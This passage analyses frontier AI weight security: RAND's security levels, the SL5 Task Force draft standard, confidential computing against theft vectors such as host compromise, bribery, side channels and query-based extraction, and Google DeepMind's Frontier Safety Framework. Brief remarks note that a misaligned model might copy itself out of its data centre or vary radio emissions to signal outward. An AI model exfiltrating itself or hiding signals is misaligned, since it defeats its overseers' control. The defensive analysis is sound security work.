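Most of the open design questions concern how much flexibility to give up. A device that supported only one model architecture would be easier to verify, but the developer might have to replace it when the next model used a different architecture. Letting devices copy weights to one another would help a developer add capacity quickly, but an attacker might get a counterfeit device accepted as a recipient. Training a large model requires many accelerators to keep their weights synchronised, so a device that supported training would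 have to send weights constantly, though only to its peers.

RAND also lists preventing extraction through gradients and answers as unsolved. This is hard to reconcile with its statement that the SL5 list avoids solutions that need novel research or whose feasibility is unknown. Building a strong box for accelerators may be mostly engineering, but showing that years of fine-tuning requests can't reveal the weights looks more like research.

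In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It did not think a developer could use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and it expected developers to need help from the national security community. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* later proposed a national programme to work on the hardware, software, personnel and facilities that SL5 would need, so that the government and industry would have the option of SL5 if it became strategically important.

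### The SL5 Task Force

The SL5 Task Force had begun working toward a similar option in March 2025. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), its first draft standard, came out in March 2026. Lisa Thiergart leads the group with Philip Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that hosts it. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

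Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security*, a May 2025 talk, that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that the most advanced were perhaps starting on parts of SL4. She stressed that this was her own impression, since no company publishes its level. She also said that SL5, unlike the levels below it, would require industry and government to work together.

The task force consists mostly of people who would have to implement the standard or who have defended similar systems. It has a 100-person technical track, with security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators, and a separate track of security executives. The draft's acknowledgments include the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), though the draft says that being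 listed doesn't imply endorsing everything in it. At least three of the people thanked (Jason Clinton, Vijay Bolina and Phil Venables) also appear in RAND's acknowledgments, so agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence than if they had drawn on separate groups of experts.

### An overlay on NIST's controls

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies and many high-security organisations use. The catalogue often leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in. For example, one control requires hardware to enforce the separation between "organization-defined security domains". The overlay defines these domains as the accelerator's protected environment and the host, the ordinary computer the accelerator is attached to, and adds a paragraph on what the separation has to achieve.

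The draft SL5 standard is an overlay on the NIST catalogue, so companies that already follow the catalogue can see what SL5 would add, but the draft is incomplete if read alone. It has 43 controls in ten families, chosen because they involve buildings, chips or staff vetting that take years to arrange. Later versions are to build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that handle secret information. NIST is separately developing its own overlays for AI systems and published a concept paper for them in August 2025.

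The draft assumes the same attackers as RAND's SL5, but besides the weights it protects research software, the data that goes into models and the answers that come out. It aims to prevent sabotage as well as theft. Thiergart and colleagues regard misaligned AI models as a kind of insider threat, because a model might try to copy itself out, but they leave measures specific to that problem for later versions.

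### Weight Enclaves

In the draft, everything runs on an SL5 Network with no outside connections. The network may link several sites through encrypted lines. It contains Weight Enclaves, which are smaller isolated areas for machines that handle the protected models' weights. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and hardware limits how much data can leave it.

Training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its internals all take place inside the enclaves, using only tested and signed code. Researchers may not open interactive coding sessions there. They can prototype freely in the wider network, and so can AI models that write and run their own experiments in confined environments.

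This arrangement resembles RAND's isolated network, but with much tighter rules on code and with protected accelerators inside. RAND wanted sealed devices so that a developer could keep selling access to its model. Thiergart and colleagues instead mainly have in mind a developer close to fully automating AI research, which would gain more from running its best model internally than from serving it to customers. Their network supports internal use only. A year earlier, Thiergart had listed as an open question whether public use could continue at all under SL5. The draft doesn't answer it, because it covers only the case without customers.

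Instead of adopting RAND's output limit of 50 GB a month, the draft has each developer set its own, based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. Physical limits work even if nobody notices the theft, but they depend on the model being much larger than the results that legitimate users need to take out. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest ways to send out less, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. The model could also write a high-level plan for an experiment and leave a less capable model outside the enclave to carry it out.

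The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about output limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they didn't work and would severely harm legitimate use. The draft SL5 standard relies heavily on the optimistic view, since it describes the limit as the hard cap on theft when everything else fails.

### What the accelerators must do

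The requirements for accelerators make up the draft's version of confidential computing. They all serve one aim, which is that the accelerator should protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host, taps the cables or attacks the chip itself. Put together, they describe the following sequence:

1. The accelerator starts up and checks its firmware against keys that the manufacturer embedded in the chip. It rejects unsigned firmware, even if the request comes from someone with full control of the host.
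2. It signs a record of what it loaded, using a key in protected storage that the host can't read. The party sending the weights checks this attestation before sending anything.
3. The accelerator shuts the host out of the relevant part of its memory.
4. It decrypts the weights and starts computing. If the model is spread over several accelerators, they verify one another directly, without relying on the host, and encrypt everything they exchange.
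5. It encrypts the results and only then lets the host read that memory again.

The accelerator must shut out the host before decrypting the weights. Otherwise, a hostile host could read them before losing access.

Tamper protection has to cover the computing cores and memory, where the weights are unencrypted while the model runs, as well as the part of the chip that stores the keys. Thiergart and colleagues leave the choice of mechanisms to each developer's risk assessment and mention erasing sensitive data as one possible response to an attack. They also want chipmakers to guard against tampering during design and manufacture, since a backdoor in the silicon would bypass every other protection. Before accepting a delivery, the developer should test a sample of the chips, for example to check that the host can't read protected memory.

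The draft also requires shielding on the racks that hold these machines. The shielding must reduce the power of radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion, across a wide range of frequencies. Thiergart and colleagues worry about ordinary eavesdropping, and also that an advanced model could deliberately vary the emissions to send messages out.

### When approved operations add up to a leak

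Signed code doesn't fully protect the weights from a hostile host. The host normally sends an accelerator many small operations, such as multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers) or copying a block of memory. If matrix multiplication is an approved operation, a hostile host could ask the accelerator to multiply the weights by the identity matrix, which leaves any matrix unchanged, and to return the result as if it were an answer. Every operation would have a valid signature. The attacker would also have to pose as a user, because the accelerator would encrypt the output for the supposed user.

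Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current products have no mechanism to prevent it. They see two promising approaches. In one, the accelerator's firmware checks that operations arrive in an approved order. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, does this and also removes the need to trust the main processor. In the other, the developer merges the small operations into larger fused kernels and verifies that these can't leak data, separately or together. A developer could do this without waiting for a chipmaker, but it would be more work for its engineers.

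Fused kernels come closest to RAND's idea of a device that can do only a few things, but signed software would impose the restriction, whereas RAND wanted the hardware to do so. The draft leaves open whether either approach is practical for training or for research on a model's internals.

### Where the draft parts from RAND

On several points, the draft is closer to RAND's SL4 TEE than to RAND's SL5 device. For example, it doesn't require the weights to stay inside the accelerator. They arrive there encrypted, so an encrypted copy can be stored on a disk elsewhere in the enclave, where a thief could steal it and try to get the key later.

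The draft standard also allows weights to move between enclaves. When a transfer exceeds the output limit, the developer must move the data on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that a developer could train a model at several sites by carrying updates between them each day. Under RAND's rules, only the sealed device may take weights out of the isolated network, and the monthly cap would rule out most of that traffic. The draft is more practical for a developer with several data centres, but it relies more heavily on keeping the keys safe.

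Neither document gives a usable test for the accelerator's enclosure, because RAND names a level that doesn't exist and the draft names none. The draft does require at least FIPS 140-3 Level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between sites. Each connection needs two of these devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the data. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that Level 3 is enough against these attackers, and note that the NSA certifies stronger equipment for government use.

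The draft also lacks RAND's requirement for formal verification of critical hardware, though that may change because the current version covers only part of what SL5 needs. Neither scheme requires government accreditation of a developer's facilities. Under the draft, the company's own security chief or site security manager would certify them. Thiergart and colleagues question whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

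### The gap between the draft and the chips on sale

According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't meet the draft's requirement that the accelerator control its own memory isolation and code verification, because both depend on a TEE on the main processor. This dependence exposes the accelerator to attacks on the main processor, such as those of autumn 2025. The manufacturers' threat models also exclude physical attacks, so a developer can't simply switch on the tamper protection that the draft requires.

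These gaps seem to have remained after the first release. A web copy of the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), marked as updated on 4 June 2026, is still labelled version 0.1 and still has 43 controls. Its *security architecture* section repeats the criticism of Blackwell.

Chipmakers have to design most of these features into a chip before tapeout, the point at which the design goes to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues say that such features take years to develop, and they urge AI companies to write the requirements into their purchase contracts while chipmakers are still designing the next chips.

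The target date of 2028 or 2029 leaves little time for this, and developers may automate AI research before they meet the standard. The standard is meant for that situation, and the draft cites OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated AI researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology's web page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the default path, companies will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether accelerators that meet the requirements will be available in time.

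## Which thefts confidential computing is credited with preventing

RAND makes only two claims for confidential computing. Its summary recommends it "to secure the weights during use and reduce the attack surface" (the places where an intruder could try to get in). The chapter on security levels repeats the first claim among its main points about SL4. Neither passage specifies which thefts a TEE would stop.

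The tables in RAND's report don't list these thefts either. Of the eight tables, two list and score the 38 attack vectors, five give the measures for each level, and the last collects all the measures in one grid. The grid has a row for protecting weights in transport and use, where confidential computing is the only entry at SL4, but it has no column for attack vectors. The claim that RAND recommends TEEs against spies or disloyal staff is therefore an inference, though perhaps a reasonable one.

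Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls everything outside the TEE, including the server, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. They take their goal from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, which wants reading a TEE's contents to no longer be an "economically or logically viable attack." This goal concerns the cost of an attack and applies only while the program runs.

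Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that a cyberattacker has to get into the network, move through it, overcome whatever protects the weights (such as encryption or a device that holds them) and stay undetected. Confidential computing mostly affects the third task. An intruder can still steal a password and explore the network for months, but should find nothing readable on the server that runs the model.

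### Matching a TEE to the 38 attack vectors

RAND describes its attack vectors in enough detail for a reader to work out where a TEE would help. The table below gives Nevo and colleagues' scores for OC4, the attackers SL4 is meant to stop. The last column is a reconstruction that RAND has not endorsed. It assumes a TEE that meets all three SL4 conditions, which are physical protection, a key that only the TEE holds, and audited code.

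| Category of attack | Vectors | OC4 scores | Likely effect of the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 4 to 5 | Code on the host can't read the weights; a flaw in the code inside the TEE can still expose them |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | 3 to 5 | Most stolen logins no longer lead to the weights; those of people who approve code might |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 2 to 3 | Little help, since a TEE depends on the same kinds of encryption and signatures |
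| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 3 to 5 | A stray encrypted copy is useless to a thief; a stray readable copy is as dangerous as before |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | 2 to 5 | Little help against hostile components inside the TEE, none against copying through answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | 2 to 4 | Encrypted links defeat wiretaps; side-channel attacks may reveal the key |
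| Physical access | 7 | 1 to 4 | Depends on how well the hardware resists tampering |
| Supply chain | 3 | 3 to 5 | Helps if the bad component is outside the TEE |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 3 to 4 | Stops people who run the machines, but not enough colluding people who approve the code |

Confidential computing seems to help most against the attacks that are most likely to succeed for state-backed hackers. Seven of the eight vectors in the first two categories score 4 or 5 for OC4, which means at least a 60 percent chance of success. Attacks on the TEE itself score much lower. Penetrating physical hardware security, side-channel attacks, and stealing the secrets that a security protocol relies on, such as a vendor's signing key, each score 2.

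This comparison is rough because each score covers a single step of an attack, and because the experts agreed least about physical and side-channel attacks, which matter most once a TEE is in place. A TEE also leaves some easy routes open. Planting a flaw in the machine-learning supply chain and finding a less secure copy of the weights both score 5 for OC4.

RAND warns that attackers can reach the weights through several independent paths, and that spending more on defending against one category of attack doesn't make up for gaps in another. Closing the most popular path is valuable, but a capable attacker will look for another.

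### Malicious code on the host machine

A state-backed group could use a convincing email to take over an engineer's laptop and find a login there for the servers that run the model. It could then use a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, to gain full control of one server's operating system. Nevo and colleagues give OC4 attackers a score of 5 for each of these steps: social engineering, expanding illegitimate access, and finding and exploiting a zero-day.

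On an ordinary server, the group could then read the weights from memory. Attackers already steal less valuable data this way. RAND cites NotPetya, a destructive worm estimated to have cost more than $10 billion. It used a tool called mimikatz to take passwords from computers' memory, then used those passwords to reach more machines. RAND also cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw revealed in January 2024 that let a malicious program extract private data from GPU memory, possibly including weights.

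With a TEE, the same program finds only encrypted data in the protected memory. This is due to hardware isolation, which is part of the definition of a TEE and not one of RAND's three conditions. The conditions matter for the group's next attempts. They won't find the decryption key on the host or in a key service, because only the TEE has it. If they send the TEE messages crafted to extract the weights, the audited code determines whether any message can make it release them. Physical protection doesn't matter here, since nobody has entered the building.

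An attacker can still exploit a flaw in the code inside the TEE, because that code has to process data that the hostile host supplies. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point to the small programs inside a TEE that contact key management services and look up network addresses. An attacker on the host could impersonate the server at the other end and send a malformed reply that triggers a bug. If the TEE contains a full Linux kernel and a machine-learning library, it has many more places for such bugs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that if a developer lets the protected program decrypt weights in debug mode, an attacker can observe the decryption.

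An attacker may therefore succeed with several zero-days where one would not be enough. RAND treats access to zero-days at scale as a separate attack vector because defending against an attacker with 50 is very different from defending against one with two. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Chinese regulations require any researcher or organisation with a footprint in China to report vulnerabilities to the government, which passes them to its hackers. He wouldn't be surprised if China had dozens or hundreds of zero-days.

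These flaws still have some value to an attacker, but a TEE reduces the amount of code in which a flaw can expose the weights. That is probably what RAND means by reducing the attack surface. The size of the reduction depends on how much code the developer puts inside the TEE.

The group could also use the model without stealing it. An attacker who controls the host can send their own queries to the TEE, and if the developer checks users' identities and monitors for abuse outside the TEE, the attacker can bypass both safeguards. This is serious, but unlike access through a stolen copy of the weights, it ends when the developer discovers the intrusion and shuts down the machine.

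### A bribed administrator

Nevo and colleagues score both bribery and extortion at 4 for OC3 and OC4. Whether a TEE helps depends on which administrator is bribed.

An administrator who runs the servers has full control of the host, as the hackers above do, and hardware isolation keeps both from stealing the weights. It also stops a cloud provider's staff, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that a developer could place its model on another company's machines without sharing the weights with that company.

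An administrator of an outside key service is more dangerous, because they could change its rule about who may decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list recruiting insiders as one way attackers could get this access. RAND's second condition removes the threat, since no service holds the key and there is no rule to change.

That condition would also deal with a problem that several experts described to RAND. Even companies with many layers of security may give a few people emergency access to everything, including all the relevant encryption keys. These people may work in technical operations, in the legal department or with law enforcement, and some have little technical training. RAND is particularly worried about this access because it bypasses so many defences at once. If only the TEE ever holds the key, nobody has an emergency copy to sell, but the developer also has no copy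 to use in a real emergency.

RAND's third condition addresses a bribed engineer who adds a leak to the code inside the TEE, but an attacker might still add a leak after the audit. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider the environment where developers build this code a lucrative target, because anything added there ends up in the TEE with the readable weights.

The SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, is a well-known case of this kind. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that hackers, thought to be working for Russian intelligence, hid a backdoor in SolarWinds' software updates. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the hackers chose more than 200 of them for further attack. Computers normally check an update's signature to confirm who sent it, but this check can't detect that the sender's own system was compromised. A TEE would have the same weakness if the developer unknowingly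 signed a tampered program. Reproducible builds would help the developer detect the tampering.

Finally, a TEE cannot prevent a theft if enough of the auditors and signers are corrupt and cooperate. In Nevo's illustration, 50 employees can read the weights and each has a 98 percent chance of not leaking them, so the chance of at least one leak is about 64 percent. If a TEE reduced the 50 to ten people who can approve code, the chance that at least one of them is corrupt would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. If every change also needed two approvals, the attacker would need at least two corrupt people among the ten, and the chance would fall to about 1.6 percent.

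The calculation optimistically assumes that people turn corrupt independently, but one bribed employee may recruit another. It still shows how a TEE and a rule requiring two approvals support each other. A single administrator can read an ordinary server's memory without approval, so the developer can't enforce the rule there. A TEE makes the approved program the only way to access the weights, and the developer can require two people to sign that program.

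Confidential computing does not stop theft by staff who handle the weights before the developer encrypts them for the TEE. A bribed researcher with a readable copy can steal it. RAND mentions leftover training files and temporary copies that researchers forget to delete, and cites a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee whose stolen laptop held personal data on 17.5 million people.

### An attacker with physical access to a server

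An attacker may get into the server room by posing as a technician or bribing a real one. Nevo and colleagues score direct physical access to sensitive systems at 1, 1, 3, 3 and 4. They score getting past physical access controls at 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5, and defeating physical hardware security at 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3.

What a TEE does for the developer depends on what the intruder does in the room:

- **Taking a disk.** The disk holds encrypted weights, so the thief gets nothing usable without the key. Ordinary encryption at rest already provides this protection, as long as the key is not on the same disk.
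- **Plugging in a device.** RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker remote control of a computer. This turns physical access into malicious code on the host, which hardware isolation is meant to stop.
- **Removing the memory.** Memory chips keep their contents for a short time after the power goes off, so an attacker can move them to another machine and read them. This is called a cold boot attack, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic list it among the risks to a TEE. If the processor encrypts its memory properly, the attacker reads only scrambled data.
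- **Tapping the connections between chips.** RAND's first condition is meant to prevent this, which is how researchers broke the Intel and AMD TEEs in 2025.

A more patient intruder might measure the machine's power use without opening it. Nevo explained to Rodriguez and Harris how this works with RSA, a common encryption method. RSA involves raising one number to the power of another, which a computer does through multiplications and squarings. The two operations use different amounts of electricity, so someone who tracks the power use can work out the secret number and break the encryption within minutes. The attack is old, and careful designers now guard against it, but the principle applies to any chip that handles a key.

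Side-channel attacks are a bigger concern for a TEE than for the weights themselves. RAND reports that many experts think nobody could leak a full set of weights this way, because the weights are too large and the signals too slow. But an encryption key is only about 32 bytes, and with confidential computing, an attacker who has the key and a copy of the encrypted file has the model. The weights' size therefore protects them much less if the encrypted file is easy to get.

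If the thief takes the whole server, the outcome depends on how the TEE stores its key. A key held only in the TEE's memory disappears when the thief cuts the power. A key that survives a restart is more convenient for the developer, but the thief might be able to restart the server elsewhere, have it decrypt the weights and query the model, with unlimited time to attack the hardware. An outside key service would be safer in this one case, because it could refuse to release the key to a stolen server. RAND's second condition, which protects against bribed key administrators, therefore makes a stolen server somewhat more useful to the thief, unless the developer accepts losing the key at every shutdown.

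### Copying through the public interface

Even when a TEE works perfectly, the model inside it still answers questions, and the answers carry some information about the weights. RAND lists two attacks that use only these answers. In model extraction, the attacker works out the weights from many answers. In model distillation, the attacker trains a new model to imitate the answers, without learning the original weights.

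RAND cites research that extracted the embedding matrices of several OpenAI models using only ordinary customer access. An embedding matrix turns tokens into numbers and is a small part of a language model. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought extracting the rest would be very easy, and others thought it obviously infeasible. RAND also cites an older case, the COMP128-1 algorithm, which early mobile networks used to authenticate phones. It was designed to keep its key secret, but attackers could recover the key by running the algorithm repeatedly. AI models have no such protection built in, but they are vastly larger than a phone's key.

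Nevo and colleagues score extraction at 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, and distillation at 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. They note that the nature of these and the other AI-specific attacks could change very rapidly, so the 2024 scores deserve little weight in 2026. None of the three SL4 conditions helps against either attack. The third explicitly permits the leak, since it allows the audited code to output the model's response and nothing else.

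RAND puts the defences against these attacks under a separate heading, model resilience. They include a cap on questions per login at SL3, a step that reconstructs the model's output at SL4, and answering in constant time at SL5, so that response times reveal nothing.

Confidential computing can make distillation harder to spot. RAND's SL3 list includes monitoring for malicious queries. If a developer uses the TEE to hide customers' questions from its own staff as well as to protect the weights, the staff can no longer look for someone sending millions of systematic questions. The developer would have to put the monitoring software inside the TEE, adding to the code that auditors must check.

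### What a limit on outgoing data adds

The SL4 benchmark also includes a hardware limit on how much data can leave the system that holds the weights. RAND suggests a limit of about 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. For a 1 TB model, that is 50 GB a year, so a thief who used the whole allowance would need 20 years to remove a full copy. If a tenth of the data is enough to build a usable model, as RAND advises defenders to assume, the theft would take two years.

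The times are the same for a model of any size, because the limit is proportional to the size of the weights. The number of years is the fraction of the data the thief needs divided by 0.05. A thief who can cut each weight from 16 bits to four needs a quarter of the data, which takes five years to steal.

Two years is longer than an OC4 operation, which RAND defines as lasting about a year. A typical state-backed group would get only half the data it needed, even if it used the entire allowance from the first day. An OC5 operation lasts several years, so it could finish. The limit is therefore fairly well suited to the attackers SL4 is meant to stop, but only if a tenth of the data is a good estimate of what they need. If a thirtieth were enough, the theft would take eight months.

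The thief also has to share the allowance with legitimate traffic, which makes the limit hard for a busy service to meet. An allowance of 50 GB a year is about 1.6 kilobytes a second, or roughly 400 tokens of plain text a second. A service that produced a billion tokens a day would send out about 4 GB daily and use up the year's allowance in less than two weeks. Compressing the text would help, but probably not enough for a popular product.

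A developer could get around this by running 30 separate setups, each with its own copy of the model and its own 50 GB limit. But an attacker who controlled all 30 could take a different piece of the weights from each, for a total of 1.5 TB a year. That is enough for a full copy in eight months or a tenth of one in about 24 days. To keep the two-year figure, the developer would have to apply a single limit across all setups that hold the same model, which would bring back the problem with legitimate traffic. Numbers like these may help explain why RAND's experts disagreed so sharply about whether output limits are practical.

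Even so, the limit on outgoing data covers some of the thefts that a TEE misses. It works against a corrupt team of auditors, a tampered program and a flaw inside the TEE, because the weights still have to leave through a narrow connection however the thief got them. It does nothing against someone who carries the hardware out of the building. The TEE's encryption and physical protection are the defense against that. The limit is also weak against distillation, because 50 GB of text is about 12 billion tokens, which would be a very large set of examples for training an imitation.

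The two defences can also undermine each other. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a developer may store encrypted weights with less protection than the TEE itself, for example in ordinary cloud storage. A thief could then download the encrypted terabyte from there and would need to send only the 32-byte key through the restricted connection, which takes a fiftieth of a second at 1.6 kilobytes a second. The output limit therefore matters only if the developer keeps the encrypted copies behind it too. RAND's SL4 rules on isolated storage seem to require this, but a developer that adopted only the TEE could easily miss it.

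### Why confidential computing is not at SL3

Applied strictly, RAND's placement rule would put confidential computing below SL4. It would put defences against bribery at SL3 and defences against hostile code on the host even lower, because attacks on unpatched software score 3 for OC1 and individual zero-days score 2 for OC2.

Few vectors in the table point to SL4. Ten first score above 1 for OC1, five for OC2, 14 for OC3, eight for OC4, and one, a military takeover, for OC5. The eight at OC4 include side-channel attacks and defeating physical hardware security, but these are mainly ways of attacking a TEE, not reasons to have one.

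RAND doesn't explain the placement. Three explanations seem plausible, all of them inferences.

The hardware was immature in 2024, which explains the words "when available" better than it explains the level RAND chose for confidential computing. RAND may have hesitated to ask for it from companies still working toward SL3, but it could have written "when available" at SL3 too, and it listed measures at SL5 that nobody had yet developed.

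RAND's distrust of software at SL4 better explains why it calls for confidential computing at that level. On this reading, RAND wants confidential computing as a stronger replacement for SL3's restricted software interfaces once attackers are skilled enough to break them.

The scores give this explanation some support. The score for access to zero-days at scale rises from 2 for OC3 to 4 for OC4, the sort of jump that would make software defences unreliable. Bribery scores 4 for both classes, so it is no reason to strengthen the defence at SL4 in particular. If this explanation is right, RAND chose the level with hackers in mind, and protection against bribed administrators is a side benefit.

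The third explanation is layered defence. SL4 requires two more independent security layers than SL3, and a TEE is an obvious candidate for one of them. This probably contributed, but it doesn't explain why RAND chose confidential computing over other measures.

Even the second explanation leaves a gap at SL3. Nevo and colleagues give OC3 attackers a score of 4 for exploiting individual zero-days and 5 for expanding their access once inside. A criminal gang could therefore plausibly take over an SL3 server, where nothing protects the weights in memory. RAND seems to have judged that a small attack surface and two layers would usually keep such a gang off the server. A developer that doubts this has good reason to adopt confidential computing before aiming for SL4. This fits RAND's decision to list it among its urgent priorities.

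## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

RAND can't require developers to use its security levels, so the levels' effect depends on developers' own policies. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, refers to the levels in its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework defines "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model could contribute to severe harm if Google took no precautions. One example is a model that gives people with modest resources real help with a biological weapon. When a model comes close to a threshold, Google assesses the danger and decides how to protect the weights and on what terms to release the model.

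Google DeepMind lists four versions of the framework, dated May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. Version 3.1, from April 2026, was still the newest in late September (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). Version 1.0 names confidential computing as a way to protect weights, while versions 3.0 and 3.1 don't mention it.

### The scale in version 1.0

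Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* used its own scale, from 0 to 4, and gave a rough RAND equivalent for every level above 0. It cited RAND's working paper because the final RAND report came out the same month as the framework.

| Google's level | Main measures | Rough RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| 0, status quo | Multi-factor login, basic access control, ordinary secure development | None given |
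| 1, controlled access | Few people can reach the weights of the most valuable models; locked-down storage | 3 |
| 2, lockdown of unilateral access | Outside the core research team, nobody can reach the weights alone without a business reason | 3 to 4 |
| 3, high-trust developer environments | People who can still reach the weights alone must use hardened, closely logged workstations | 4 |
| 4, advanced protection | People generally can't read the weights at all, even with a colleague's approval; TPUs with confidential computing; dedicated hardware | 5 |

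TPUs (tensor processing units) are accelerators that Google designs. Level 4 also calls for a minimal "trusted computing base", the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. The aim is to make it hard for even well-funded attackers to find a flaw they can use.

Google placed confidential computing one step higher than RAND did. At its equivalent of RAND's fourth level, Google calls for hardened workstations, which control how engineers reach the weights but don't protect the weights from an intruder who can read a server's memory. These equivalents are approximate, though, and RAND's scale wasn't final when Google made the comparison.

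In another way, Google's entry requires more than RAND's. RAND's SL4 condition on code describes a program that runs a finished model and returns its answers. Google's level 4 includes dedicated hardware for both training and serving users, so a Google model at that level might never exist in readable form on an ordinary machine. The entry is too short to make clear whether Google meant the confidential TPUs to be used for training too.

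Version 1.0, published in 2024, defined thresholds for autonomy, biology, hacking and machine-learning research but left matching them to security levels for later. It therefore did not specify which models needed level 4 or commit Google to using confidential computing for the most dangerous ones. Google said that if a model reached the warning point before suitable protections were ready, it would pause further development or deployment or add other protocols. Because no levels were assigned, nobody outside the company could tell which protections would count as suitable.

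### A RAND level for each threshold

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) added a recommended security level for each threshold, to show where the company most needed to prevent theft. By version 3.0 (2025), the framework used RAND's security level numbers directly. Version 3.1 (2026) raised three of the five recommendations.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
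|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Cyber uplift 1 | Helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | SL2 | SL2+ |
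| Machine-learning research, acceleration 1 | Has already sped up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate | SL3 | SL3 |
| Machine-learning research, automation 1 | Can fully replace any Google team working on improving AI, at comparable cost | SL4 | SL4 |

SL2+ is a level Google created by adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. These measures include background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and round-the-clock incident response. RAND places insiders and criminal gangs in OC3, the class of attackers SL3 is meant to stop, so Google is trying to stop some of the same attackers without recommending SL3.

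Google stops short of SL3 on biological and similar weapons because, it argues, the people who would gain most from such a model have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to steal it the way an OC3 group could. But an OC3 group could steal the weights and sell or publish them, and then anyone with the hardware could use them. Google's argument depends on OC3 groups having little reason to do this, which it doesn't try to show. It accepts that a leak of such a model could be highly damaging, because defences against some of these weapons are hard to build.

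Google concedes that well-resourced states might want a model that could help with cyberattacks. It still recommends SL2+, because defenders could automate their own work and society could adapt after a theft, so the harm stronger security would do to innovation is "likely not warranted". In RAND's terms, that means accepting a substantial risk that a state could steal the weights. The argument also depends on how quickly defenders respond, since a thief could use the model immediately while they were still fixing their systems.

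Google's reasons on manipulation are similar. It expects the harm to build up slowly and thinks social defences could work.

Google is more worried about models that speed up AI research, because a thief could use one to build stronger models with the other dangerous capabilities. It recommends only SL3 for the acceleration threshold because it expects the speed-up to come from models integrated into a company's workflows, which would make the weights alone less useful to a thief. At the automation threshold, anyone with the weights and enough computers could reach far more powerful systems in a short time, which Google says could be catastrophic if nobody had an effective defence. It recommends SL4 for this threshold despite the cost, and says the whole frontier AI field must adopt it.

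The Frontier Safety Framework does not recommend RAND's SL5 for any threshold. In 2024, Google placed confidential computing at roughly SL5, so by that mapping, none of its current recommendations would call for it.

### Goals without the benchmarks

The recommendation of SL4 for automated research does not include a recommendation of confidential computing, although RAND lists it at SL4. In a footnote to versions 3.0 and 3.1, Google DeepMind explains that it uses RAND's numbers to mean "the security goals and principles in the RAND framework, rather than the benchmarks". It supports this with RAND's own warning that the benchmarks are not a compliance regime.

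RAND includes confidential computing in its benchmark for SL4 but not in the level's goal, which is to stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups. Google could reach SL4 in the sense Google intends without running a model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

Google's examples for SL4 are consistent with this: isolating the weights, improving data centre security, hardening infrastructure further and minimising the attack surface. A TEE could contribute to the first and the last, but Google doesn't mention TEEs, and it says only that the level "may include" such measures. It also expects the measures for each level to change substantially as research on AI security advances.

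This use of RAND's levels is fair to RAND, and in one respect it is more demanding than following the benchmark. The benchmark's words "when available" let a developer put off confidential computing, but a developer that follows the goal has to stop the attackers with whatever hardware exists or admit that it can't.

Google would therefore still need a defense against state-backed hackers who take over a server and read the decrypted weights from its memory. The footnote leaves the choice of defense to Google, which might use hardware to limit outgoing data, run so little software on the server that hackers rarely get in, or decide that a TEE is the best option.

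The disadvantage is that outsiders have less to check. An auditor could test whether a company runs its models in TEEs, whereas under the framework, Google judges whether a system would likely stop a foreign intelligence service. Google says it tests its infrastructure with simulated attacks and other assessments, but it doesn't promise to publish the results.

RAND's scale also fits some of Google's concerns imperfectly. Version 3.1 aims to prevent people from tampering with weights as well as stealing them, and Google hopes the same measures will stop a model from copying itself out. Google DeepMind acknowledges that RAND didn't design its scale for the machine-learning research thresholds, but uses it there because it is the most useful reference available.

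### How firm the SL4 recommendation is

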